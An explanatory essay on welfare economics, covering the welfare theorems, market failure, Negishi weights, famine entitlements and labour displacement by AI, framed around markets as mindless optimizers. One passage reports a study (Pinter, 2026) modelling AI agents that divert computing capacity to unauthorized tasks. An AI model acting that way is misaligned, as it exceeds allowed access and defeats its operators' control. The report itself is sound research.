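# The welfare theorems, market failure, and when mindless optimization serves human ends

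## How a market can optimize without a mind

Welfare economics studies when a way of producing and distributing goods leaves people as well off as possible. Its central results, the two fundamental welfare theorems, give conditions under which a market does well by that standard even though nobody in it is aiming for the overall result. The theory of market failure covers what happens when one of those conditions fails. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence are interested in both because a market is a familiar example of a powerful process that steers the world without wanting anything.

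### A bad cocoa harvest

Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana dominate the world's cocoa exports. In the 2023/24 season, heavy rains there spread black pod disease, and dry spells followed. World production fell 12.9 percent, to 4.368 million tonnes, according to the International Cocoa Organization's *August 2025 Quarterly Bulletin of Cocoa Statistics* (2025). The New York price passed $10,000 a tonne in March 2024 and briefly exceeded $12,000 that December, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Cocoa whiplash* (2026).

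People then used less cocoa. Shoppers bought less chocolate, and manufacturers shrank their packs, switched to cheaper substitutes and added more nuts (Business Report, 2026; BakeryandSnacks). Grindings, the quantity of beans processed into cocoa products and the usual measure of demand, fell by 4.8 percent in the season of the bad harvest. Warehouse stocks covered much of the remaining gap. Grindings fell by another 3.3 percent the following season, although production had by then recovered by 8.5 percent (Food Business MEA, *ICCO cuts global cocoa surplus forecast to 37,000 T*, 2026). ICCO's *Cocoa Market Report July 2025* (2025) states only that persistently high prices "may have dampened consumption", but a fall is what one would expect. A shopper in Osaka could pick a smaller bar without having heard of black pod disease, and nobody decided whose share of the world's cocoa should shrink.

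### The basic terms

In economics, a trader is anyone who buys or sells, and an allocation specifies everything each trader ends up with. A price is the rate at which a good exchanges for money or for another good. Prices and an allocation together make a competitive equilibrium when every trader does the best they can at those prices and the amount people want to buy equals the amount on offer.

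Suppose five chocolate makers each want one sack of cocoa, and the most they would pay is $12, $10, $8, $6 and $4. When four sacks are for sale, a price of $5 balances supply and demand, because four makers will pay it and the fifth won't. Then the harvest fails and only two sacks arrive. Four makers still want a sack at $5, so they bid against each other until the makers who would pay at most $6 and $8 drop out and the price settles between $8 and $10, say at $9. The two sacks go to the makers who value them at $12 and $10. Their combined value of $22 is the most that two sacks can have among these five buyers, and nobody had to compute it. In this sense a market is an optimizer, meaning a system that pushes some quantity up or down, whether or not anything in it wants that result.

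The outcome is also Pareto efficient, which means that no feasible change would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If a rationing office instead gave a sack to the $6 maker and none to the $12 maker, its allocation would not be efficient, because the $6 maker could sell the sack to the $12 maker for $9 and leave each of them $3 better off. Pareto efficiency is a modest standard, though. The market outcome is efficient whether the $6 maker bid low because its customers cared little for chocolate or because they were poor.

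The example also leaves out everyone who is not buying or selling cocoa. An externality is an effect of one party's choice on another that no price reflects. If a grower clears forest to plant more cocoa and the village downstream floods as a result, the village bears a cost that appears in neither the grower's accounts nor the price of a sack. Growers will clear more forest than they would if they had to pay for the flooding.

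### Smith's limited claim

The idea that people can produce a good result without aiming at it is much older than this vocabulary. Its best-known statement is in Adam Smith's *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries of Such Goods*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He was arguing against the duties and bans that gave British producers a monopoly of their home market. A merchant, he reasoned, prefers to employ his capital at home because it is more secure there, and puts it wherever the product will be worth most. The country's revenue is the value of everything its industry produces, so each merchant who raises the value of his own product also raises the country's revenue, and is "led by an invisible hand" to promote something he never intended.

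Smith wrote only that a person pursuing his own interest "frequently" serves society better than one who sets out to serve it, and he listed exceptions. He defended the Navigation Act, which reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships, because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. He accepted a duty on imports where the same goods made at home were already taxed. He also thought that humanity might require a government to withdraw long-standing protection slowly, for the sake of the workers who depended on it.

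Cass (2025), in *In Search of the Invisible Hand*, argues that mid-twentieth-century economists, including Paul Samuelson and Friedrich Hayek, exaggerated this conditional remark into a general faith in markets. Smith's claim is plainly conditional in the chapter. But Cass, the founder of the policy group American Compass, also counts a preference for domestic industry among the conditions and uses it to argue for policies that support such industry. This is hard to reconcile with the same chapter, where Smith calls protection of the home market, in almost all cases, "either a useless or a hurtful regulation". In Smith's argument, merchants already have this preference for their own reasons, so the law does not need to supply it.

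### Hayek on prices as information

Smith remarked in passing that a person on the spot can judge where to put his capital much better than any statesman. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, developed the idea into a theory. If one mind knew what everybody wanted, what resources existed and what could be done with them, Hayek argued, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. No mind ever knows all this. The relevant facts include which machine is idle and which ship is about to sail half empty, and many of them are lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. It therefore makes sense to leave decisions to the people who know the local facts. But those people know little about the rest of the economy, so they need some way of fitting their plans to everyone else's.

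Prices coordinate people's decisions without anyone directing the whole market. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or someone discovers a profitable new use for the metal. Its price rises, and its users economize. Some switch to a substitute, whose price then rises too, so its users also economize, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought any tin. Hardly any of them know what started it. Hayek thought it significant that they do not even need to know whether supply had fallen or demand had risen. He compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" that lets producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

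Hayek claimed that under this system people "move in the right direction". He expected the adjustments to be imperfect, and to work less well the more rigid prices become. The cocoa market supports his point about rigidity. The governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana regulate the price farmers receive and sell much of the crop in advance, and when the world price dropped below the guaranteed domestic price, traders were reluctant to buy at a loss. By early 2026 cocoa futures had fallen about 70 percent from their peak, yet BakeryandSnacks reports that American chocolate prices were 14 percent higher than a year before.

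His point about causes needs a qualification too. A buyer deciding how much cocoa to order this month can ignore the reason for the shortage. A company deciding whether to redesign its recipes for good would like to know whether the trouble was one wet season or the swollen shoot disease that affects roughly a third of Ghana's cocoa land, and the day's price does not separate the two. (Prices for delivery in later years help somewhat.)

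Hayek was also suspicious of equilibrium analysis, the style of economics to which the welfare theorems belong. It starts from facts that the economist assumes to be known, so he thought it skipped the main problem of how scattered knowledge gets used at all. He considered it only a useful preliminary. His objection leaves the proofs of the theorems intact but affects what one can conclude from them about a market that is still adjusting.

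### What "mindless" means

The remark that a market works without a mind can mean several things, and people often run them together.

The claim that a market can optimize without a mind may mean that the market will do well even if its traders are quite simple. Economists have simulated markets in which programs bid at random within their budgets. But the cocoa story doesn't depend on traders being simple. The people who buy beans for chocolate companies are clever and plan years ahead.

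It may instead concern what the traders aim at. A cocoa buyer can understand the world market in detail and still have no view on how the world's cocoa should be divided. She buys for her firm, much as Smith's merchant "intends only his own gain".

Or it may mean that nothing in the market as a whole, neither any one part nor any pattern across all the trades, represents a goal for the overall outcome.

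Mindless optimization here means optimization in which nothing represents or desires the overall outcome. The traders in such a market may be intelligent, but neither they nor the market aims at that outcome. Replacing the cocoa buyers with AI agents (AI systems that act for a person or a firm) would therefore leave the market just as mindless, however capable the agents were, as long as each pursued only its own firm's business. But a planning office that divided up the cocoa by a crude rule of thumb would not be mindless, because somebody in it would be considering the whole division.

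### Whether the market is itself an agent

There is a case, though a disputed one, for calling a market an agent, which philosophers define as something that has goals and acts on them. When a government caps a price, scarcity shows up as queues, worse quality and under-the-table payments. When it bans a trade, the goods travel through third countries. After a currency collapses, people keep trading in foreign notes. Inventories, contracts and debts let past decisions shape later ones, much as memory does. We can't ask fish about their goals, but we credit them with agency on roughly this kind of evidence, because they persist, adapt and recover when disturbed.

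The usual reply is that the goals of individual people fully explain each of these responses. The man in the queue wants petrol and the smuggler wants money, and we can predict nothing more by assuming that the market has a goal too. Recovery after a disturbance is also a weak test for having a goal, since water behind a dam rises until it flows around the side.

A sharper test is whether the market's choices fit any single ranking of outcomes, as a consistent agent's would. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that they generally do not, because what a market will accept depends on how wealth is divided among its traders. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) works through an example with two traders. Its arithmetic swaps the traders' holdings, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion. Let *p* be the number of peppers a trader holds and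 *m* the number of mushrooms. Alice's satisfaction is log *p* + ½ log *m*, and Bob's is ½ log *p* + log *m*, so Alice favours peppers and Bob favours mushrooms. When one mushroom costs three peppers, Alice is content with six peppers for every mushroom she holds, and Bob with one and a half.

An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Suppose Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. The trade would multiply her peppers by 1.5, a gain of log 1.5 (about 0.18), and halve her mushrooms, a loss of ½ log 2 (about 0.15), so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything instead, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade would triple his peppers, a gain of ½ log 3 (about 0.24), and halve his mushrooms, a loss of log 2 (about 0.30), so he refuses. Alice and Bob respond differently even though the market price is the same in both cases.

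Soares thinks capable traders would find gains that their separate vetoes block. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice rejects the first because she would lose a pepper, and Bob rejects the second because he would lose mushrooms. Yet if they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob one pepper, each would end up one pepper ahead. Traders who can write contracts have a reason to arrange this, and the more such contracts they write, the more the group behaves like one agent with a consistent ranking of who gets what. Wentworth, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), conceded the argument but noted that most economists deny that real markets have a "representative agent", a single maximizer whose preferences could stand in for everyone's.

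The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Soares describes what very capable traders would do if nothing stopped them from making contracts, while the economists describe markets as they are. Even a market whose outcomes fit a consistent ranking could be mindless, since nothing in it would have to represent that ranking. For example, the five chocolate makers reached the largest possible total without anybody knowing what it was.

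### Why markets come up in arguments about AI

*We Shouldn't Fear Superintelligence*, an essay on the AI forum LessWrong, treats markets as already superintelligent and asks, on that basis, how much AI threatens humanity. *A market is a neural network* compares money passing from consumers to firms, and from firms to their suppliers, with the way training adjusts a neural network from its output backwards. Its author admits that the analogy is sketchy and leaves out externalities. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who has a Chicago doctorate and wrote a free-market textbook, makes gloomier use of the comparison. He credits markets with making most people in developed countries richer than medieval kings, but thinks the same markets are probably steering humanity towards an artificial superintelligence that nobody can control.

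Researchers have also studied markets as a possible restraint on AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, and finds that prices limit the diversion but that a shared risk of loss weakens this effect. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy (2026)* proposes that an economy run entirely by AI should serve people by providing what their purchases indicate they want.

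The pessimists are right that a market shows an optimizer can do great harm without malice or any desire at all, and the flooded village is a small example. But the same mindless market that leads growers to clear the forest also leads shoppers to leave scarce cocoa to those who will pay more for it, so the absence of a mind cannot be what causes the harm. In the example of the five makers, every cost and benefit fell on somebody who was party to a sale, no maker could set the price alone, and all of them knew what a sack contained. The village's loss fell outside every sale. The more useful questions are which conditions of this kind an optimizer needs if it is to serve people who are not directing it, and how badly things go when one of them fails.

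## The two welfare theorems and what each condition does

The two welfare theorems give exact conditions of this kind for competitive markets. Under the conditions of the first theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Under the stronger conditions of the second, a market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if the traders start with the right endowments. An endowment is what a trader owns before trading, including the ability to work. The full statements of the theorems follow.

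The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if every trader takes prices as given, markets are complete (everything anyone cares about has a price), there are no externalities, every trader's wants can always be satisfied a little further, and the total value of all goods is finite.

*Second theorem.* Suppose in addition that preferences and production are convex, which roughly means that traders like mixtures and that producing on a larger scale brings no advantage. Then every Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some prices and some distribution of endowments.

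### Ana and Ben

Ana owns ten apples and Ben owns ten loaves of bread. Each person's satisfaction, which economists call utility, equals their number of apples multiplied by their number of loaves, so both have a utility of zero before trading. The MIT economist David Autor uses an economy of this kind to teach the welfare theorems in *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, because two people and two goods are enough to show how the theorems work.

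Let an apple and a loaf each cost $1. Ana's apples are worth $10, so she can afford any combination of apples and loaves that costs $10. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so she chooses five of each and gets a utility of 25. Ben reasons the same way. Ana wants to sell five apples and Ben wants to buy five, so supply equals demand and this is a competitive equilibrium.

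At most prices, Ana and Ben would together want more of one good than exists and less of the other. If apples cost $2 and loaves $1, Ana would have $20 to spend and choose five apples and ten loaves. Ben would have $10 and choose two and a half apples and five loaves. Together they would want fifteen loaves when only ten exist, and two and a half apples would be left over. In Autor's notes, an imaginary auctioneer keeps announcing new prices until the mismatches disappear.

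When Ana and Ben each have five apples and five loaves, no other division helps one of them without hurting the other. To do at least as well as she does with five of each, Ana needs numbers of apples and loaves whose product is at least 25. Their sum must then be at least 10, and it is exactly 10 only when both numbers are five. The same is true of Ben. Together they need at least twenty items and only twenty exist, so each must have exactly five apples and five loaves.

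Any other division that gives each trader as many apples as loaves is also efficient, including one that leaves Ana with one of each and Ben with nine of each. The endowments determine which of these allocations the market reaches and so, in effect, how much each trader's satisfaction counts.

### The proof of the first theorem

When every item costs $1, the number of items equals their total cost in dollars. The general proof uses total cost instead of the number of items. It compares any competitive equilibrium with an alternative allocation that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

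1. Any trader who is better off under the alternative has a bundle of goods that costs more, at the equilibrium prices, than that trader's wealth. Otherwise the trader would have bought it already.
2. Any trader who is just as well off as before has a bundle that costs at least as much as their wealth. If it cost less, the trader could have spent the remainder on something slightly better.
3. Added up over all the traders, the alternative therefore costs more than their combined wealth.
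4. Their combined wealth is the value of all the goods in the economy. The alternative must then use more of some good than exists, so it is not feasible.

If firms turn some goods into others, step 4 also relies on their maximizing profit at the equilibrium prices, which means no other production plan open to them would yield goods worth more at those prices.

Step 1 depends on price-taking. Given his tastes, Ben always spends half of his wealth on apples, so he will pay five loaves in total however many apples Ana sells. Suppose Ana knows this and offers only one apple. She ends up with nine apples and five loaves, a utility of 45, while Ben has one apple and five loaves, a utility of 5. Both would be better off if Ana had seven of each and Ben three of each, with utilities of 49 and 9. At the going price of five loaves an apple, seven of each is worth 42 loaves, while the ten apples Ana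 started with are worth 50. She therefore prefers a bundle that costs less than her wealth, which contradicts step 1. She can't get that bundle by trading, because selling more apples would lower the price. Autor concedes that price-taking is contrived when there are only two traders, but thinks it realistic when there are many.

An externality also breaks step 1. Suppose Ben throws his apple cores into Ana's garden, and each apple he eats lowers her utility by 5. She can't change this by shopping differently, so they still trade until each has five apples and five loaves, and her utility is 25 − 25 = 0. Now give Ana six apples and three and a half loaves, and Ben four apples and six and a half loaves. Ben's utility rises from 25 to 26. Ana's rises to 21 − 20 = 1, although her new bundle costs only $9.50. She gains because Ben eats fewer apples, and the cost of her own bundle doesn't include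 that benefit.

Markets must be complete because the proof can rule out an alternative as too expensive only if everything in it has a price. If there were no market in which to exchange apples for bread, Ana and Ben could only keep what they own, and both would stay at zero. A missing bread market is unusual, but a farmer may well be unable to buy a contract that pays out if next year's harvest fails.

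Step 2 depends on the condition that wants can always be satisfied a little further. Suppose Ben gets nothing from more than three apples or three loaves. Five of each is still an equilibrium, since he can't do better with his $10. But if he gave Ana his two surplus apples and two surplus loaves, her utility would rise from 25 to 49 and his would not fall. His new bundle costs $6, and the remaining $4 of his wealth covers Ana's extra goods. The condition is quite weak, because it requires only that some small change would please the trader. It can fail for a buyer with a fixed target, such as a central bank that wants a particular inflation rate.

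Autor lists two more conditions, that trading is free and that traders have full information. If some of Ben's loaves are rotten and Ana can't tell which, the bundle she chooses may not be the best one she could have afforded, and step 1 fails again.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Tabarrok Corrects Rodrik (and a Lot of Textbooks)* points out that a market with only a few firms can also be efficient.

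### What the proof assumes about the traders

The four-step proof uses only the fact that anything Ana or Ben would prefer to the bundle they end up with costs more than they have. It doesn't depend on what either of them thinks, so Ana doesn't need to know Ben's tastes, how many loaves exist or what efficiency is. Two simple programs that always bought five of each when the prices were equal would reach the same allocation, and that allocation would be efficient by the same argument.

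But maximizing is a strong requirement, even though it isn't a psychological one. "Better" in the proof means better according to whatever ranking a trader's choices maximize. If Ben buys apples because of a misleading advertisement, the proof still holds, and the outcome is efficient by the ranking the advertisement gave him, whether or not that is good for him. Similarly, an AI agent that shops for somebody serves its owner only as far as it ranks bundles the way the owner would.

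### Infinitely many generations

The remaining condition, that the total value of all goods is finite, holds when there are finitely many traders and goods. It can fail in an economy that continues forever.

Hellwig (2023), in *The Economics of Hilbert's Hotel*, explains the failure with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms, all occupied. Guest 1 owns room 1, guest 2 owns room 2, and so on. Each guest values the next room twice as much as their own and has no use for any other. Room 1 costs $1, and each later room costs three times as much as the one before. The next room is only twice as good as a guest's own but costs three times what their own would sell for, so everybody stays put, and this is a competitive equilibrium. Yet if all the guests moved up one room at once, every one of them would be better off.

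The first two steps of the proof still hold, since each guest's new room costs more than that guest's wealth. The proof fails when these amounts are summed over all the guests. The first three guests own rooms worth 1 + 3 + 9 = $13, and their new rooms cost 3 + 9 + 27 = $39. For any finite group, the new rooms cost more than the old ones, and the group can't make the move using only its own rooms, because its last member needs a room owned by someone outside the group. For all the guests together, both totals are infinite, so it no longer follows that the new allocation costs more than everything the guests own, and step 4 no longer produces a contradiction.

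Economists care about the hotel because it has the same structure as the overlapping-generations model, which Maurice Allais developed in 1947 and Paul Samuelson in 1958. In Hellwig's simplest version, everybody lives for two periods and receives some food when young and none when old. The food doesn't keep. People value a meal in old age twice as much as a meal in youth. If the price of food triples each period, the young eat all they have and go hungry when old, and this is an equilibrium. Everyone would be better off if the young always gave their food to the old, as in a pension scheme that pays today's retirees out of today's contributions. If there were a last generation, the scheme would harm it, because it would give up its food and get nothing back.

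Hellwig shows that the equilibrium is just as inefficient if everyone, born and unborn, can trade in one complete market at the start, so the problem is not a missing market caused by people's inability to trade before they are born. Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, reports the same conclusion from his 1971 analysis, which traced the inefficiency solely to the unbounded horizon. Each person's wealth in the model is finite even when society's is not. Shell and Yves Balasko also showed that the equilibrium is still efficient in a limited sense, because no rearrangement that changes only finitely many people's consumption can improve on it.

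The total is finite if prices fall fast enough. If people valued a meal in old age half as much as one in youth, then prices that fell by a third each period would support the same equilibrium. For every dollar of food in the first period, the total value would be 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …, or $3. The proof would then hold, so eating everything in youth would be efficient.

Land usually removes the problem as well. A field's price reflects all the rent it will ever yield. If distant harvests were so valuable that this total was infinite, nobody could afford the field. *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover* (Hirano and Toda, 2026) gives the standard version of this result. Under balanced growth, land keeps the interest rate above the growth rate, which makes the equilibrium efficient. Households that live forever or leave bequests can also remove the problem. *Existence and Calculation of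 Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (2025) describes both remedies and proves that some economies have efficient equilibria even without land. The infinite horizon is still a gap in the theorem, but it is less worrying than the hotel suggests for an economy with land and balanced growth.

### Convexity and the second theorem

Suppose a government wants Ben, who has a large family, to end up with eight apples and eight loaves, and Ana with two of each. This allocation is efficient, and the government can reach it by changing only the endowments. It gives six of Ana's apples to Ben and lets the two trade. At $1 each, Ana's remaining four apples buy her two of each good. Ben now has six apples and ten loaves, worth $16 in total, and he trades two loaves for two apples to get eight of each.

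The general proof requires finding prices that make the chosen allocation an equilibrium. One set contains every combination of total apples and total loaves that could make everybody better off than under the chosen allocation. Another contains every combination that the economy can supply. Because the allocation is efficient, the two sets do not overlap. If both are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of a set stays inside it, then a straight line fits between them. (With more than two goods, it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The slope of this line gives the prices. At these prices, nobody can find anything better that costs less than what they have, and no firm can make a larger profit. A technical condition, which holds if every trader has some wealth, then ensures that anything better costs strictly more.

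Ana's preferences are convex. She gets a utility of 16 from either two apples and eight loaves or eight apples and two loaves, but 25 from the bundle halfway between them, five of each. Convexity is harder to satisfy in production, because many industries have increasing returns, meaning that the average cost of a unit falls as output grows.

Suppose Ben now has to bake his bread. He has ten hours. Heating the oven takes four hours of work, and each hour after that yields two loaves. If his utility is his free hours multiplied by his loaves, his best plan is to work seven hours, which leaves him three free hours and six loaves, for a utility of 18. Now let a bakery hire Ben at $10 an hour and sell him the bread. Once the oven is hot, each loaf costs $5 in wages. At a price of $5 or less, the bakery can never recover the $40 spent heating the oven, so it closes. At any higher price, every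 extra loaf adds to its profit, so a price-taking bakery wants to bake without limit. No price leads it to bake exactly six loaves, so the market cannot support the efficient plan.

The first theorem doesn't require convexity, but it applies only to competitive equilibria. This economy has none, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore matters a good deal for welfare, as Arrow and Debreu noted in 1954 when they proved that one exists under quite general conditions, including convexity.

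### Transfers that nobody can avoid

Increasing returns also played a part in the history of the second theorem. In 1938 the economist Harold Hotelling proposed that natural monopolies such as railways should charge only what an extra unit costs them, and that the government should cover their losses with lump-sum taxes, whose amount doesn't depend on anything the taxpayer does. According to *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated* (Blaug 2007), the second theorem emerged from the debate over this proposal.

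The transfer of Ana's six apples has to be a lump sum as well. If she grew the apples, and the government took six because she had ten, she would grow fewer next year. To avoid this, the government would have to base the transfer on something she can't change, such as her talent for growing apples. But it can't observe her talent directly, and she has a reason to understate it. Blaug notes that a tax on people whose last names begin with a vowel would be hard to avoid, but it would have no political support and would not help the people the government wants to help.

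Autor argues from the second theorem that efficiency and equality do not inherently conflict, so it is generally better to redistribute by lump sums than to interfere with prices. Blaug thinks this has almost no practical value. He quotes William Baumol, who called the theorem a "fairy tale" because lump-sum transfers are impossible. A government makes such transfers to correct a distribution it dislikes, so people who expect them will change what they do. In their widely used graduate textbook, Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green admit that the government would have to know everyone's preferences and endowments and be able to tell who is who, but they still call the theorem a useful reference point. Blaug asks how such an impractical theorem can be one.

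Blaug's argument is stronger on the practical question. The second theorem requires a government to have the kind of information that Hayek thought no central office could collect. Actual governments tax income, which they can observe, but the tax discourages some people from earning it. This brings back the conflict between efficiency and equality that the theorem seemed to remove.

### Where the theorems came from

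The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto stated the first theorem in 1906. Enrico Barone, who worked with him, extended the analysis in a 1908 article about how a socialist ministry of production would run an economy. Barone concluded that prices, wages and interest would all reappear in such an economy, perhaps under other names. Oskar Lange presented the two theorems together in 1942.

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, working independently, published the modern treatment in 1951. Earlier writers had relied on calculus, which works poorly when a trader consumes none of some good or has preferences with kinks. The newer proofs compare total costs, as the four steps above do. Debreu's *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (1954) defined equilibrium in the form the proof needs, as a state in which no consumer can become better off without spending more and no producer can make a larger profit.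 Blaug traces the labels "first and second optimality theorems" to a 1963 article by Arrow on medical care.

Blaug calls it "a historical travesty" to present the first theorem as a formal version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, as many textbooks do. He grants that Smith's passage about merchants and the value of their product comes close to the theorem. But the proof requires price-taking, and the idea of a market in which no firm can influence the price goes back only to Augustin Cournot in 1838. For Smith, competition was a process of rivalry in which sellers undercut one another and buyers outbid one another. The theorem describes only the state in which such a process might end. Blaug adds that Smith was mainly interested in how nations grow richer, and the concept of efficiency appears nowhere in *The Wealth of Nations*.

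Blaug also complains that economists spend many pages proving the theorems and then tell students that the conditions don't hold. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, is more forgiving and treats the competitive model as an ideal that may approximate reality. Autor suggests using the theorem to assess a proposed market intervention, by first working out why the market's allocation is not optimal and how the intervention would fix that. The theorem helps with this even when several of its conditions fail, because its proof shows what each one contributes.

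Blaug's remarks about growth are harder to answer. The proof compares different uses of the same resources and known techniques, so it has no bearing on how quickly an economy invents new techniques. Efficiency and invention can even conflict. A patent grants a temporary monopoly, which is inefficient by the first theorem's standard, but governments accept it because it helps new knowledge spread. People who credit markets with making developed countries rich are making a claim about growth, which neither theorem supports.

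## Whose wants the market serves, and with what weight

A market's allocation can be efficient no matter how unequal the traders' endowments are. Those endowments affect how much weight each trader's satisfaction has in the allocation, and a 1960 result gives one way to measure that weight.

### Negishi's weights

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Each trader's welfare weight is inversely proportional to the utility that one more dollar would bring them, so people who would gain little from an extra dollar get large weights.

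Suppose Ana owns eight apples and eight loaves and Ben owns two of each, so she has 80 percent of everything and he has 20 percent. Let a person with *x* apples and *y* loaves have a utility of ln *x* + ln *y*. This is the logarithm of the product used earlier, so it leads to the same choices. At $1 an item, each wants equal numbers of apples and loaves. They already have that, so nobody trades.

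Ana's wealth is $16 and Ben's is $4. Each spends half on each good, so an extra dollar adds 2/*W* to the utility of someone with wealth *W*, which is 1/8 for Ana and 1/2 for Ben. Ana's weight is therefore four times Ben's. If the weights add up to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as Ana's and Ben's shares of wealth. With these weights, moving a dollar's worth of goods from Ana to Ben brings no gain, because 0.8 × 1/8 equals 0.2 × 1/2. With equal weights, such transfers would keep bringing a gain until each had five apples and five loaves.

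Ben's weight shrinks with his share. With 1 percent of everything, he has a tenth of an apple, a tenth of a loaf and a weight of 0.01. With nothing, he has a weight of zero. All of these allocations are efficient, because Ben can gain only what Ana gives up. As his share approaches zero, his utility falls without limit, but his weight shrinks fast enough that his term in the weighted sum of utilities also approaches zero.

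Nobody in the market chooses the weights. Negishi's method for proving that an equilibrium exists shows where they come from. With equal weights, the sum is largest when Ana and Ben each have five of each good, a bundle that costs $10. Ben can afford only $4 and Ana has $6 left over, so we lower his weight, raise hers and try again. Negishi proved that some set of weights makes every trader's bundle cost exactly what that trader can spend.

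A short comment on the paper in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* concludes that the people who need goods least get the greatest weight. This is right only if the utility scale measures need. Suppose utility is instead the square root of apples times loaves. Ana and Ben would shop exactly as before, but an extra dollar would now add half a unit to either person's utility, so their weights would be equal. We can't tell from their purchases which scale is correct. Waldmann (2014) explains in *Welfare Economics* that modern economists treat utility only as a ranking, and that rankings can't meaningfully be added across people. To say that the market favours Ana, one has to judge that a dollar matters more to Ben. That is an ethical judgement, though most people would make it about a man with two loaves.

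### Equilibrium without survival

The case in which Ben's share reaches zero is more than a mathematical limit. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that the standard model excludes starvation by assuming that everybody could survive without trading. Few people could do that. Coles and Hammond drop the assumption and model an economy of small farmers who care only about how much they eat.

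A village with 100 people and 150 acres fits their example. An acre yields one sack of grain and takes one month's work. Everyone can work for four months and needs one sack to stay alive. Fifty villagers own three acres each, and the other fifty own only their ability to work.

The harvest is 150 sacks, which is enough to feed everybody. But the owners can do 200 months of work themselves and their land needs only 150 months, so the wage falls to zero. The landless have nothing else to sell that anyone will pay for. Each owner eats three sacks, and the fifty landless people starve.

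This outcome is a competitive equilibrium, and it is efficient because the only way to feed a landless villager is to take grain from an owner. Coles and Hammond conclude that such starvation is not a market failure, and more competition would not prevent it.

If everyone could work for only two months, the owners would have to hire help. The wage would be half a sack a month, just enough to keep a worker alive, and 25 of the landless would find work while 25 identical neighbours starved. (Coles and Hammond use a slightly looser definition of equilibrium here, since those who starve would gladly work at that wage.)

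The government could give everyone an acre and a half, enough for each villager to grow 1.5 sacks. It could also leave ownership unchanged and tax rents. In the original example an acre rents for one sack, so a tax of two-thirds raises 100 sacks. Divided equally, that gives everyone one sack, and the owners still eat two each.

A food subsidy would do nothing for the landless if they have no income to spend on grain, and Coles and Hammond show that it fails even when they earn wages. The price farmers receive rises by the full amount of the subsidy, buyers pay as much as before, and the taxes that fund the subsidy cancel the farmers' gain. This result depends on their assumption that grain always needs land and labour in the same proportion. They also doubt that private charity would be enough, since each donor would rather somebody else paid.

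### Sen on famine

The economist Amartya Sen had already traced a similar mechanism in real famines. In *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen (1985) defines a person's entitlements as all the bundles of goods they can legally acquire by using or trading what they own. The term implies no moral approval. People starve when none of these bundles contains enough food. They may have lost part of their endowment, such as their land or health, or it may now trade for less.

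According to Sen, food per head did not fall significantly in Bengal before the famine of 1943. War spending raised incomes in Calcutta, but much of the rural labouring class did not share in the boom and could not compete for food. Fishermen lived by selling fish to buy grain, a cheaper source of calories, so a fall in the price of fish relative to grain was disastrous for them. The form of pay also mattered. A sharecropper paid with part of the crop is safer when food prices rise than a labourer who has to buy food, according to the London Review of Books review of Sen's *Poverty and Famines*.

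Food may even leave a starving region. Sen gives the examples of Ireland in the 1840s and the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973. Traders send food where buyers can pay more for it, and the same process moved scarce cocoa to the chocolate makers who would pay the most for it.

Sen's evidence is in dispute. Bowbrick (1986), in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, accuses him of misrepresenting his sources in more than thirty places and rejects the entitlement theory altogether. If Bengal was short of food, it is a poor example of a famine amid plenty. The concept of entitlements would still be useful, because even in a shortage one needs to explain why some groups starve and others don't. Sen himself counts the Sahel famines of the early 1970s as cases in which food per head fell. These famines also don't show that people would starve under perfect markets, since the markets involved were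 far from perfect. Sen thinks Smith, for instance, probably underestimated how much grain traders manipulate prices.

The right response to a famine depends partly on whether people lack money or the market lacks food. If people lack money, a government can give them cash and leave traders to bring the food. Sen saw several advantages in this, such as letting families stay at home instead of moving to relief camps. But he accepted that cash may work too slowly in an acute famine and may be easier to steal.

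### If labour loses its value

Like the landless villagers, most people own little besides their ability to work. If AI can do the same work for less, the market value of that ability falls. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider the case in which a worker's output becomes worth less than the cost of living.

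Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model how this might happen. Production in their model requires cognitive work and physical capital, which includes chips and robots. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and keeps a share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, cognitive work becomes abundant, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. Ownership of capital is very unequal. They cite US inequality figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything).

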